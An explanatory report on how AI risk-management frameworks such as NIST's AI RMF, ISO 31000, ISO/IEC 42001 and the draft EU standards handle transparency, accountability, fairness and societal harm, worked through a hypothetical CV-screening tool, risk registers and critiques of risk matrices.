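# How AI risk-management frameworks handle transparency, accountability, fairness and societal harm

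## What an AI risk-management framework is

An AI risk-management framework is a written method for finding, judging and reducing the risks of the AI systems an organisation builds or uses. Risk here combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. The best-known framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Most of the others come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two bodies in Geneva that write their AI standards together. All are voluntary, although some laws reward organisations that follow them.

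Banks, engineers and safety officers developed risk management before AI existed, to deal with bad debts, collapsing bridges and injured workers. AI frameworks extend it to ethical concerns: nobody can tell how a system reached an output, nobody answers for the result, some groups fare worse than others for no good reason, or society at large is harmed. A method developed for bad debts may not suit unfairness, and whether it does depends a good deal on how the method works.

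In a hypothetical case, an employer that receives 12,000 job applications a year buys an AI tool to screen them. The tool scores each application, and the employer's recruiters use the scores to decide whom to interview. The vendor built the tool by adding its own instructions and scoring rules to another company's language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce text), which it pays to use. The frameworks distinguish the developer, which builds a system, from the deployer, which puts it to use. Here the employer is the deployer, the vendor is the developer of the tool, and the other company is the developer of the model. The employer sees little besides the scores, and the vendor knows its own scoring rules but not what went into the model's training.

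### The risk process

The common ancestor of the AI frameworks is ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk of any kind, which ISO first published in 2009 and revised in 2018. An organisation that follows it begins by deciding what the exercise covers and how much risk it is prepared to bear. It then goes through five steps, again and again for as long as the activity lasts. A dull example from the hiring case shows each of them at work:

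1. **Identify.** The employer's staff list what could go wrong. A recruiter has noticed that the tool garbles CVs laid out in two columns, so a good applicant could get a low score because of page layout.
2. **Analyse.** They estimate how often this happens and how much it matters. Suppose 5% of applicants use two columns, which is 600 people a year, and the tool misreads a quarter of them in a trial. Then about 150 people a year get a score that has little to do with their merits, and some of them lose an interview over it.
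3. **Evaluate.** They compare the estimate with the employer's risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. If management had settled on at most 20 wrongly scored applicants a year from any single cause, 150 is far too many.
4. **Treat.** They choose what to do. The employer could avoid the risk by dropping the tool, reduce it with a technical fix, share it through a contract that makes the vendor pay for errors, or accept it. It decides to convert every CV to plain text first, and the error rate falls to one in fifty. The 12 people a year whom the tool still misreads are the residual risk, the part left over after treatment.
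5. **Monitor.** They check a sample of CVs every few months, because the vendor may update the tool and the model's developer may change the model without the employer noticing. Whatever they find goes back to the first step.

Organisations usually record the results in a risk register, a table that lists each risk with its score, the person responsible for it and the measures taken.

The arithmetic in the example is easy because everyone agrees what a misread CV is. Deciding whose loss counts is harder. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which is wider than the everyday meaning because it includes good effects as well as bad. It also ties risk to somebody's aims, in practice the organisation's. Under this definition, an employer whose only aims are good hires and no lawsuits would consider the 150 applicants only so far as losing them deprives it of talent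 or leads to legal fees, while an employer that also aims to treat applicants properly would count them in their own right.

The draft risk standard for the EU's AI law departs from ISO 31000 on this point. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated in May as prEN 18228, treats risk as the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Its scope clause expressly excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face. An employer could therefore follow ISO 31000 faultlessly and still miss most of what the European draft covers.

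### NIST's framework

Congress ordered the American framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST consulted companies, academics and the public through workshops and two drafts, and released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suited to organisations of any size in any sector. The first part explains how to think about AI risk and what makes a system trustworthy. The second, called the Core, sets out the method for managing that risk.

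NIST (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable (it does its job and continues to do so); safe; secure and resilient against attacks and accidents; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable (people can find out how it reached an output and what the output means for the purpose at hand); privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The list covers opacity, unclear responsibility and unfairness, but not societal harm. The framework includes societal harm among the impacts that an organisation should describe once it has worked out where and how it will use a system.

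The Core has four functions, each divided into categories and subcategories:

- **Govern** covers the organisation itself: its policies, its inventory of AI systems, who has which responsibility. Under one subcategory, senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Under another, the organisation has a plan for failures in high-risk systems that it bought from somebody else, which is the hiring employer's situation.
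- **Map** covers the setting. The employer would write down what the tool is for, who will use it, which laws apply, and how likely and how large its effects on applicants and others might be. NIST expects an initial decision at this point on whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure** covers testing, before the system goes live and regularly afterwards. It has subcategories for safety, security, privacy, fairness, environmental impact and so on, and organisations should also document the risks that they cannot or will not measure.
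- **Manage** covers what happens next. The organisation ranks its risks and responds to each by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it, and records the residual risk for later buyers and end users.

Map, Measure and Manage correspond loosely to the five steps of ISO 31000. Map covers identification and the first estimate of likelihood, Measure covers the rest of the analysis and much of the monitoring, and Manage covers treatment. Govern concerns the company in which the steps take place and has no counterpart among them. NIST treats it as running through the other three functions.

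NIST wrote the subcategories as outcomes, with little about how to reach them. The fairness outcome is essentially that someone has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. It includes no specific test or pass mark, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. NIST also states that the actions are not a checklist, that users may take the functions in any order once some governance is in place, and that they may pick only the subcategories they want. This flexibility makes the framework usable by organisations as different as a hospital and a games studio. It also means that a buyer learns little from a vendor's statement that it "follows the NIST AI RMF" without asking which parts it followed and with what results. NIST offers no certification that would answer those questions.

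Two companion documents add some detail to the framework. The Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for achieving the outcomes in the Core. The Generative AI Profile, released in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images or other content, so it is directly relevant to a screening tool built on a language model. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile, with each action linked to one of the four functions. A third document may follow, since NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026, according to the agency's project web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

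### The ISO/IEC standards

A joint committee of ISO and IEC, called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, develops their AI standards, which delegates from national standards bodies draft. The committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was preparing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Their topics range from terminology to the treatment of unwanted bias. Two of the standards matter most for risk management, and outsiders can easily miss the difference between them.

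ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice on AI where the general text is too thin. Its annexes cover typical sources of AI risk and how the risk-management steps fit the stages of a system's life. Its advice is worded with "should", so an employer can adopt what is useful and ignore the rest. Auditors cannot certify an employer against it because it sets no requirements.

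ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, uses "shall" to state its requirements. It is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation's procedures, not to the performance of its products. It is modelled on ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. All three use a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which the organisation sets objectives and procedures, carries them out, audits itself and corrects what went wrong. To be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must, among other things, assess its risks, study how its systems may affect people and society, and choose controls from a catalogue.

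An accredited certification body then sends auditors, who assess the organisation's management system. A certificate typically lasts three years, as Dhiman reports, with a surveillance audit every year. Since 2025, certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. If the vendor in the hiring case shows the employer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the employer learns that the vendor has a policy, named people in charge and a working risk assessment, and reviews them regularly, but not that the tool ranks applicants well or fairly. A conscientious vendor is more likely to catch a bad tool, so the certificate is some indirect evidence about the product, though a buyer could easily overestimate its strength.

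Dhiman, a technical programme manager who compared these documents with the EU's AI law, makes the same distinction. NIST's framework covers managing risk over a system's life, ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's procedures, and the EU law covers the individual system and the roles of the companies that sell and use it. He warns that the tables now popular with compliance teams, which match ISO clauses to NIST functions and EU articles, hide these differences. His paper is based on reading the documents, not on studying companies that use them, but that is the right kind of evidence for a claim about what the documents cover.

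### How voluntary documents gain legal force

The EU has the most elaborate arrangement. Its AI Act, a binding regulation of 2024, imposes broad duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for hiring. These duties include running a risk-management system and ensuring human oversight. To find out what satisfies them, a company can consult harmonised standards, which are technical documents that CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. A company that conforms to a standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that it meets those requirements.

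A standard creates this presumption only after the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, first drafts the standard. National members comment and vote on the draft in a stage called the Enquiry, and normally vote again at the end. After publication, the Commission reviews the text against the Act before listing it, as its *General FAQ* explains.

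In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was one reason the EU's legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

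CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their approval process. A draft that does well in the Enquiry can skip the final vote, and any comments from the Enquiry are held for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. As a result, even a good objection to a draft may come too late to change the first text with legal effect. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

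So far one standard has completed this process. EN 18286, on quality management, dates from July 2026, and the presumption of conformity took effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard mainly serves one article of the Act, Article 17, which covers the quality-management systems of companies that supply high-risk AI. The claim that "This standard changes everything", in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by its publisher CEN-CENELEC, is promotional.

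The standards closest to the ethical concerns are still unfinished. Portail Qualité lists the texts on bias, transparency and human oversight as drafts, and European Parliament Research confirms that all the standards except EN 18286 were still under development in October. The risk-management draft, prEN 18228, was open for comment in Germany until 11 November, according to the entry *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute.

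In the hiring case, EN 18286 and prEN 18228 help the vendor, because both address the company that supplies an AI system. The employer has its own duties under the Act, but if it wants a method for managing its side of the risk, it must still turn to NIST or ISO. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not give either company the presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not listed that standard in the Official Journal.

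American law uses a different device, the affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving an additional fact. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, provides one. A company sued by the state's attorney general can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through an internal review and that it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The company bears the burden of proof, whereas in Europe the presumption starts out in its favour. Because the Texas statute refers to the most recent version of the NIST profile, a federal agency can change what a Texas defendant has to prove by revising a voluntary document.

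Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, as Dhiman notes. He adds that US agencies and public purchasers increasingly treat NIST's framework as a baseline. The employer can also make the framework binding on the vendor by writing it into their contract, whatever the legislature does.

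### The position in late 2026

The Biden administration promoted version 1.0 of NIST's framework in a 2023 executive order. President Trump's administration rescinded the order in January 2025, but the framework stayed in place. NIST is now revising it, partly because the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove certain topics. NIST's pages list no date for the new version.

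The vocabulary has changed faster than the document, and under an executive order US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the news site Defense One, describes this as an attempt by the president to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. In its older sense, the term means AI far more capable than any human, but the new usage also covers ordinary systems such as tools that score CVs. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's general page on AI, published in 2017 and retitled by the end of September 2026. NIST's October bulletin, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists super intelligence alongside cybersecurity and privacy as an ordinary field of technology risk.

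NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework but has kept the name. Until the revision is finished, the current text is the January 2023 version, together with the 2024 profile for generative systems.

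## How an ethical concern becomes a risk

Suppose the employer receives a complaint that rejected applicants cannot learn why the screening tool scored them badly. Before a risk process can do much with the complaint, someone on the staff has to restate it as an event with a likelihood and a severity, and decide whose losses count towards the severity. The later steps use only this restated version, so anything it leaves out is unlikely to be added back.

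### Risk, hazard, harm, impact and wrong

In everyday English, people use several of these words as synonyms. The table distinguishes them with the example of a job applicant who asks the employer why it rejected her and gets no useful answer.

| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A possible source of harm | The tool produces scores without reasons |
| Harm | A setback that has actually happened | She repeats a mistake that a reason would have revealed, and loses two more jobs |
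| Impact | Any effect, good or bad, on anyone | Her lost jobs, but also the hours that recruiters save |
| Wrong | A breach of a duty to someone, whether or not it leaves them worse off | The employer owed her a reason and gave none |
| Risk | How likely an event is, combined with how bad its consequences would be | The prospect of the same thing happening to next year's applicants |

Harm and wrong usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone who walks across a stranger's field without damaging anything does the owner no harm, yet English law lets the owner sue for trespass. Conversely, a firm that wins a contract with a better offer harms the losing bidder without wronging it. An employer harms every applicant it turns down, but it wrongs only those whom it treats unfairly or denies something it owes them.

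NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has no separate term for a wrong. It defines risk as shown in the table and uses "negative impact" and "harm" interchangeably. Negative impacts include threats to civil liberties and rights, and can affect individuals, groups, organisations, society and the planet. The applicant's loss therefore counts under NIST's definition, whatever the employer wants. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so under that definition the loss counts if the employer aims to give people reasons, or fears how they will act if it doesn't.

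Safety engineers define risk more narrowly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast ISO 31000 with ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They prefer Guide 51 for the most advanced AI systems because it prioritizes human life and physical integrity. An unexplained job rejection threatens neither, so a company that used this definition for its dangerous systems would need another one for its hiring.

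The same hazard can also pose different risks. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023), a survey of assessment methods, sorts AI risks into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and mitigation risks. Two employers with the same tool face the same hazard, but if one rejects 50 people a year and the other rejects 10,500, the second has far greater exposure. Applicants also differ in vulnerability. Someone with three other offers can cope with an unexplained rejection more easily than someone who has been out of work for a year.

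### An explicit definition of ethical risk

Frameworks often refer to ethical risks without defining them. TAI-PRM (Trustworthy AI Project Risk Management), a method that Vyhmeister and González-Castañé developed for factories, does define them. In *Trustworthy AI*, the project's online repository, they start from the principle that organisations must handle ethical considerations as hazards. They define an ethical risk as a condition or process that may disrupt the expected behaviour or use of an AI system because someone failed to consider the requirements of trustworthy AI. They take seven requirements from a European Commission expert group, including transparency, accountability, fairness, and societal and environmental well-being.

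TAI-PRM then applies an old engineering technique, failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the ways a component can fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get a priority score of up to 1,000. Vyhmeister and González-Castañé extended the list beyond faults such as broken sensors to include more than 130 failures of trustworthiness.

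The worked example is a system that detects human bodies on a factory floor and predicts what workers will do next. Two transparency failures score 100 and 200, a safety failure scores 50, and four robustness failures score between 25 and 80. The method averages the scores under each requirement and adds the averages, which gives 150 + 50 + 57.5 = 257.5. For a system in a low risk class, that total means "tolerate", so no further action is taken. Any engineer could reproduce the calculation, but a manager who sees only 257.5 cannot tell that most of it comes from the transparency failures, or that the requirements are weighted equally only because nobody had data for better weights.

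The definition fits some ethical concerns better than others. A screening tool that gives scores without reasons may be behaving as its developer expected, in which case nothing is disrupted and the definition doesn't cover it. Reading "expected" as what people are entitled to expect would cover the tool, but all the ethical judgement would then depend on how that one word is interpreted. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) applies the notion to medical AI and summarises it without the disruption, as conditions that result from a lack of consideration of the requirements. That version doesn't cover a system whose vendor considered transparency at length and decided against it. A broader definition covers both cases: an ethical risk is the chance that an AI system or its use violates a value such as fairness or accountability.

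### Whose risk it is

ISO/IEC 42001 requires two assessments that people often treat as one. The risk assessment identifies anything that could help the organisation reach its AI objectives or prevent it from doing so. The impact assessment examines what a system could do to individuals, groups and society. The organisation must consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment, but the standard does not specify how much weight to give them.

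A hiring tool that rejects applicants without explanation can pose very different risks to the employer and to the applicants. The employer might get a few angry emails and face a small chance of a lawsuit, while applicants might repeat the same mistake for months or never discover that the tool misread their CV.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across AI risks in general. The study asked 272 AI experts who is vulnerable to 24 kinds of risk and who is responsible for addressing them, and let the experts revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. The experts rated users and affected people, a group that includes anyone subject to an AI decision, 4 to 5 out of 5 for vulnerability to nearly all the risks. For responsibility, they rated affected people only 2 to 3 across most of the risks and developers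 of general-purpose AI 4 to 5. These ratings are opinions, not measured losses. Aviation and medicine show the same pattern, since passengers and patients bear most of the danger while manufacturers and regulators do most of the prevention. Saeri and colleagues point out that those industries have mandatory standards and liability to make up for it.

A separate impact assessment only partly closes the gap. The employer's own staff may write both documents, in which case the assessment describes applicants' losses as recruiters imagine them. Asking some rejected applicants what they lost would be an easy way to improve it.

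### From complaint to register row

The employer needs numbers to fill in the row. Suppose it rejects 10,500 of its 12,000 applicants each year based on their scores. Of these, 420 write to ask why, and recruiters can give a useful answer to 70, leaving 350 without one.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The tool reports a score without reasons |
| Event | A rejected applicant asks why, and recruiters cannot say |
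| Consequence | The applicant can neither correct a mistake nor contest the decision |
| Likelihood | 5 out of 5 (about 350 cases a year) |
| Severity | 2 out of 5 |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Treatment | The vendor supplies the main reasons for each score; recruiters answer within two weeks |

Naming a source draws attention to the technical cause and to something the employer can fix. But it leaves out the employer's decision to buy and keep using a tool that gives no reasons.

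Staff can count how often the event happens. But the complaint was that rejected applicants *cannot* learn why they were rejected, which is true of far more people than the 350 who asked. The row leaves out the 10,080 who never asked, including those who assumed nobody would answer.

The consequence records the practical loss but omits the possibility that the employer owes people a reason even if they would do nothing with it. An assessor who believes in such a duty has no column for it and can only raise the severity.

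Likelihood depends on the denominator, even though it looks like the most objective entry. At least one such case a year is practically certain, while the rate is 83% among applicants who ask and about 3% among all rejected applicants. On a five-point scale with equal steps, these three likelihoods score 5, 5 and 1, so an assessor can honestly report the product of likelihood and severity as either 10 or 2.

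A single severity score covers all 350 people. A 2 seems fair for most of them, for whom the missing reason is an annoyance. But without a reason, the applicant whose two-column CV the tool garbled will never learn of the error.

The owner column requires a named person to act, which is better than leaving a complaint in somebody's inbox. But that person answers to management rather than to applicants, and cannot inspect the vendor's tool. The treatment should also bring a practical change, but it deals more directly with the row than with the complaint. For example, recruiters could send everyone a stock sentence about "the strength of the field" within two weeks, and the count of unanswered requests would fall to zero.

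Converting an ethical concern into a risk is still worthwhile because it gives someone a deadline for dealing with it. An employer can limit what is lost in the conversion by copying the original complaint into the risk register beside the corresponding entry and checking the planned response against both.

### The risk matrix and Cox's critique

Organisations often display their scores in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity whose cells run from green through yellow to red. Assessors typically rate both on a scale of 1 to 5, as Murphy and Matthews (2026) describe in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, and multiply the ratings to get the score, so the row above gets 10 out of 25. Murphy and Matthews then multiply this score by 1 − *c*/5, where *c* is the effectiveness of existing safeguards, rated from 1 to 5. If an assessor gives the safeguards full marks, the score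 drops to zero, however severe the risk is.

The best-known critique of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). Tony Cox, a risk analyst, wrote that national and international standards had helped spread matrices to fields from highway construction to counter-terrorism, but that little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He showed mathematically that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

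Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided into five equal bins numbered 1 to 5. The score is the product of the two bin numbers. It should track the expected loss, which is the product of the original probability and severity.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads a common CV format | 0.39 (bin 2) | 0.39 (bin 2) | 4 | 0.152 |
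| Hackers publish all the applications | 0.05 (bin 1) | 0.99 (bin 5) | 5 | 0.050 |

The misreading has three times the expected loss of the hacking but a lower score, so an employer with money for only one fix would spend it on the hacking risk. This happens because a bin number shows only which bin a value falls in. The cell where both numbers are 2 contains expected losses from 0.04 to 0.16, and the matrix gives all of them a 4.

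The matrix does not give extra weight to disasters, so the ranking cannot be defended on the ground that they deserve it. If the hackers' two values are swapped, so that a small loss of 0.05 is almost certain at 0.99, the score is still 5, and this small loss also outranks the misreading.

Cox also worked out when the colours can be trusted, a result that Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. If an organisation wants only the modest guarantee that every red risk has a larger expected loss than every green one, it cannot colour any cell in the lowest-likelihood column red, even for the gravest harms. That column includes risks with a probability of 0.001, whose expected loss is at most 0.001, while a risk in the green corner with likelihood and severity both 0.19 has an expected loss of 0.036.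 Many employers would still want to mark a rare but terrible injustice red. They can, but the colour then reflects a policy about grave harms, which they should write down and defend.

Reversals are most common when frequent risks are mild and severe risks are rare, which is often the case. According to Cox, a matrix can then do worse than random choice. It is also unclear whether matrices communicate risks well. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices did not always do better than plain text.

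*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on Cox and recommends fully quantitative assessment, using probability distributions instead of bins. This works for misread CVs, which staff can count, but helps much less with unexplained rejections, because a severity of 0.39 needs a unit and nobody has a unit for the harm of being rejected without a reason.

Saeri and colleagues ran into this problem on a larger scale. They gave their experts a single severity scale for ten areas of harm, on which more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage and global democratic collapse each counted as "catastrophic". They concede that these may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Cox's objection depends on comparing the matrix's rankings with true expected losses. Many ethical risks have no agreed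 figure for expected loss, so nobody can show whether the matrix ranked two of them correctly.

### How far assessors disagree

If severity has no agreed unit, different assessors may well give the same risk different scores. The evidence suggests that they often do, and that whether they do depends heavily on what they have to judge.

In the evaluation of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that prompts developers to think about harms while they prototype AI applications, raters' agreement on the likelihood and severity of possible harms was close to chance. Seven raters scored 895 harms on four-point scales, with three raters for each harm. Their average kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

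More expertise does not necessarily make ratings more consistent. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Differences between the answers accounted for only about 19% of the variation in severity ratings and 16% in likelihood ratings. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. These figures probably overstate the practical problem, because such percentages fall when ratings bunch at one end of a scale, and a typical rating was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. But the psychiatrists disagreed most about hallucinations and suicide, where consistency matters most.

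Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists' ratings differed because they had different priorities. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, another whether it would keep the person seeking help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a number that matches nobody's judgement. Three raters are too few to show how common each outlook is, but their disagreement shows that training and a shared rubric do not guarantee agreement.

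The psychiatrists' ratings of severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that they barely distinguished the two. With ratings like these, nearly every risk lies along the diagonal of a risk matrix. Cox's reversals would be rare there, but both axes would in effect measure how bad the risk looks.

Other studies found much better agreement. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight raters answered 21 questions about each threat, and a formula converted their answers into a severity level. That level matched the one from the original rater's answers in 111 of 120 cases. The figure isn't corrected for chance, and raters would often agree by chance if most threats belong in the same band. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports agreement of 0.69 to 0.85 among five annotators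 who rated the benefits, risks and mitigations from workshops. The measure, Kendall's W, compares only how raters rank items, so a harsh rater and a lenient one can agree perfectly while disagreeing about how many risks exceed the employer's tolerance.

Assessors agree more easily on facts they can look up. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two assessors score 30 security measures from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores in 60% of cases and were within one point in 97%. Disagreements clustered where documents described a safeguard but the assessors could find no direct evidence of it in the system.

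Murphy and Matthews want to use this to make AI risk scores less subjective. They replace "how likely is a bias incident?" with questions such as whether anyone has tested for bias, and list 64 observable factors, each of which can raise a rating by a point. They expect this to counter the optimism of teams facing a deadline, but they have not yet tested it in real organisations. For the register row, staff could check whether the tool supplies reasons and how many people ask for them. Staff would probably agree on the answers but still disagree about how much a missing reason matters, which is decided when the factors are chosen, before any scoring.

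Disagreement is also most damaging in the middle of a scale. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings where the typical answer was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". An organisation can usually recognise an extreme risk without a score, but it needs one for moderate risks near the limit of its tolerance, where a single point can decide whether anybody acts.

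### Two hard cases

Some wrongs don't fit the definition of risk well, even when every assessor agrees on the facts. Suppose the vendor's tool infers each applicant's health and political views from the CV, stores the results for a year and then deletes them. The inferences never affect a score, nobody outside the vendor sees them, and no applicant finds out. It is hard to name anyone who is worse off, yet most people would say the vendor wronged all 12,000 applicants.

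If severity measures loss, profiling that causes no loss carries zero risk, however often it happens. An assessor could record the chance of a leak instead, but better encryption would then resolve the recorded risk while the profiling continued. It is better to count the violation itself as a negative impact. NIST allows this by including threats to rights and by linking privacy to autonomy, dignity and people's control over facts about themselves. The draft European risk standard goes further and includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of risk. Under either approach, the assessor still has to choose a severity without a loss to measure.

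TAI-PRM does slightly better here because it also scores how hard a failure is to detect. Secret profiling might get 1 for severity, 10 for frequency and 10 for detection, which gives 100 when multiplied together. That is less than half the score tolerated in the factory example, although the method sets stricter limits for high-risk systems.

Some philosophers would say the case does involve harm, because people have an interest in not being profiled and the vendor set that interest back. This preserves the definition of risk, but it makes "harm" cover nearly everything that "wrong" covers. It also doesn't help the assessor decide what number to assign.

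The other hard case is a wrong that is certain. Suppose the employer owes applicants the information that a tool scores them, but decides not to tell them. The probability of the wrong is 1 for all 12,000 applicants. Taken literally, ISO 31000's definition of risk does not apply, because there is no uncertainty. NIST's definition still works, but the score depends on severity alone. In a five-by-five matrix, a certain wrong of severity 2 gets the same 10 points as an unlikely catastrophe rated 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity. The score does not distinguish a policy that the employer could change tomorrow from an accident.

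When a system is already causing severe harm, NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the risks. It has no equivalent rule for a mild wrong that happens to everyone. Project managers often keep a separate list of "issues", meaning problems that already exist, and the employer's silence fits better there than in a risk register. An assessor can get a likelihood for the register by changing the event to "an applicant finds out and complains", which might happen once in five years, but the entry would then measure the employer's chance of getting caught.

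## Transparency and the risk of opaque systems

A rejected job applicant who writes to the employer may want to know whether software scored her at all, how it arrived at the score, or why the score was so low. The employer can answer one of these questions honestly and leave the others unanswered.

### What happened, how and why

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on trustworthy systems, distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency is how much information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, even if they don't know they are doing so. This information can range from the training data to who decided to deploy the system, and when. Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms by which the system works, and interpretability is the meaning of its output given the system's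 purpose. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what that means to the user.

Suppose the applicant is one of the 12 people a year whose CVs the tool still misreads, and that it gave her 41 out of 100. To explain what happened, the employer could tell her that the tool scored her application on 3 March and that recruiters interviewed nobody with a score below 60. To explain how the tool scored her, the employer could say that a language model rates each CV on five criteria and the tool adds up the ratings using the vendor's weights. To explain why she scored 41, the employer could say that the tool found two years of relevant experience and the job requires five. She has seven, so only the last explanation would let her spot the mistake, but she would hardly think to ask for it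 if nobody had told her about the tool.

NIST's reason for wanting explanations is a little odd. According to the chapter, NIST assumes that *perceptions* of negative risk stem from an inability to make sense of a system's output. But this applicant's problem is real whether or not she perceives it, and a good explanation would show her that it is worse than she thought.

### Three sources of opacity

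*How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 paper by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, gives three reasons an algorithm can be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, people lack the expertise to understand it, or it is so complex that even experts cannot follow it. All three apply to the hiring tool. The vendor hides its scoring rules from competitors, and therefore from the employer. Recruiters who obtained the rules might not understand them. Nobody, including the model's developer, can fully trace how the billions of numbers inside the language model turned a CV into a rating.

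A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for the others, so it helps to match each problem with the measures in the frameworks.

| Source of opacity | Measures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Notices to applicants; documentation of data and models; provenance records | People receive documents that they cannot use |
| Lack of expertise | Explanations written for each audience; training for recruiters | A clear explanation may be false |
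| Complexity | Logs; explanation methods; simpler models | Logs show what went in and came out, but not what happened in between |

A notice tells applicants that a tool will score them. The usual document for a model is a model card, which briefly describes the model's purpose, training data, performance and known weaknesses. A provenance record traces where a dataset came from and what people did to it afterwards. Logs record details of individual cases, such as the text the tool extracted from a CV, the version of the model and the resulting score.

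Explanation methods need more of an introduction. A common one, permutation importance, shuffles one input at a time and checks how much the results change. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a version for finding the sources of unfairness. It starts from a gap *S* between two groups. For example, if 80% of the men whom a tool recommends turn out to be qualified but only 68% of the women, *S* is 12 percentage points. The tester then shuffles one input, say years of experience, at random among the applicants, measures the gap again, and repeats this *K* times. The importance of input *j* is

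*i*ⱼ = *S* − (1/*K*) Σₖ *S*ₖⱼ

where *S*ₖⱼ is the gap after the *k*th shuffle. If three shuffles give gaps of 4, 5 and 6 points, the average is 5 and the importance is 7. The tester would conclude that the tool's use of experience contributes 7 of the 12 points.

The method can miss a feature's influence. If postcode and school carry nearly the same information, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so both may appear to have little effect on the rating. The method also requires data in columns. A language model processes a whole CV at once, so the tester has to edit CVs and run them again. The model can also generate reasons for its rating, but these may not be what produced it.

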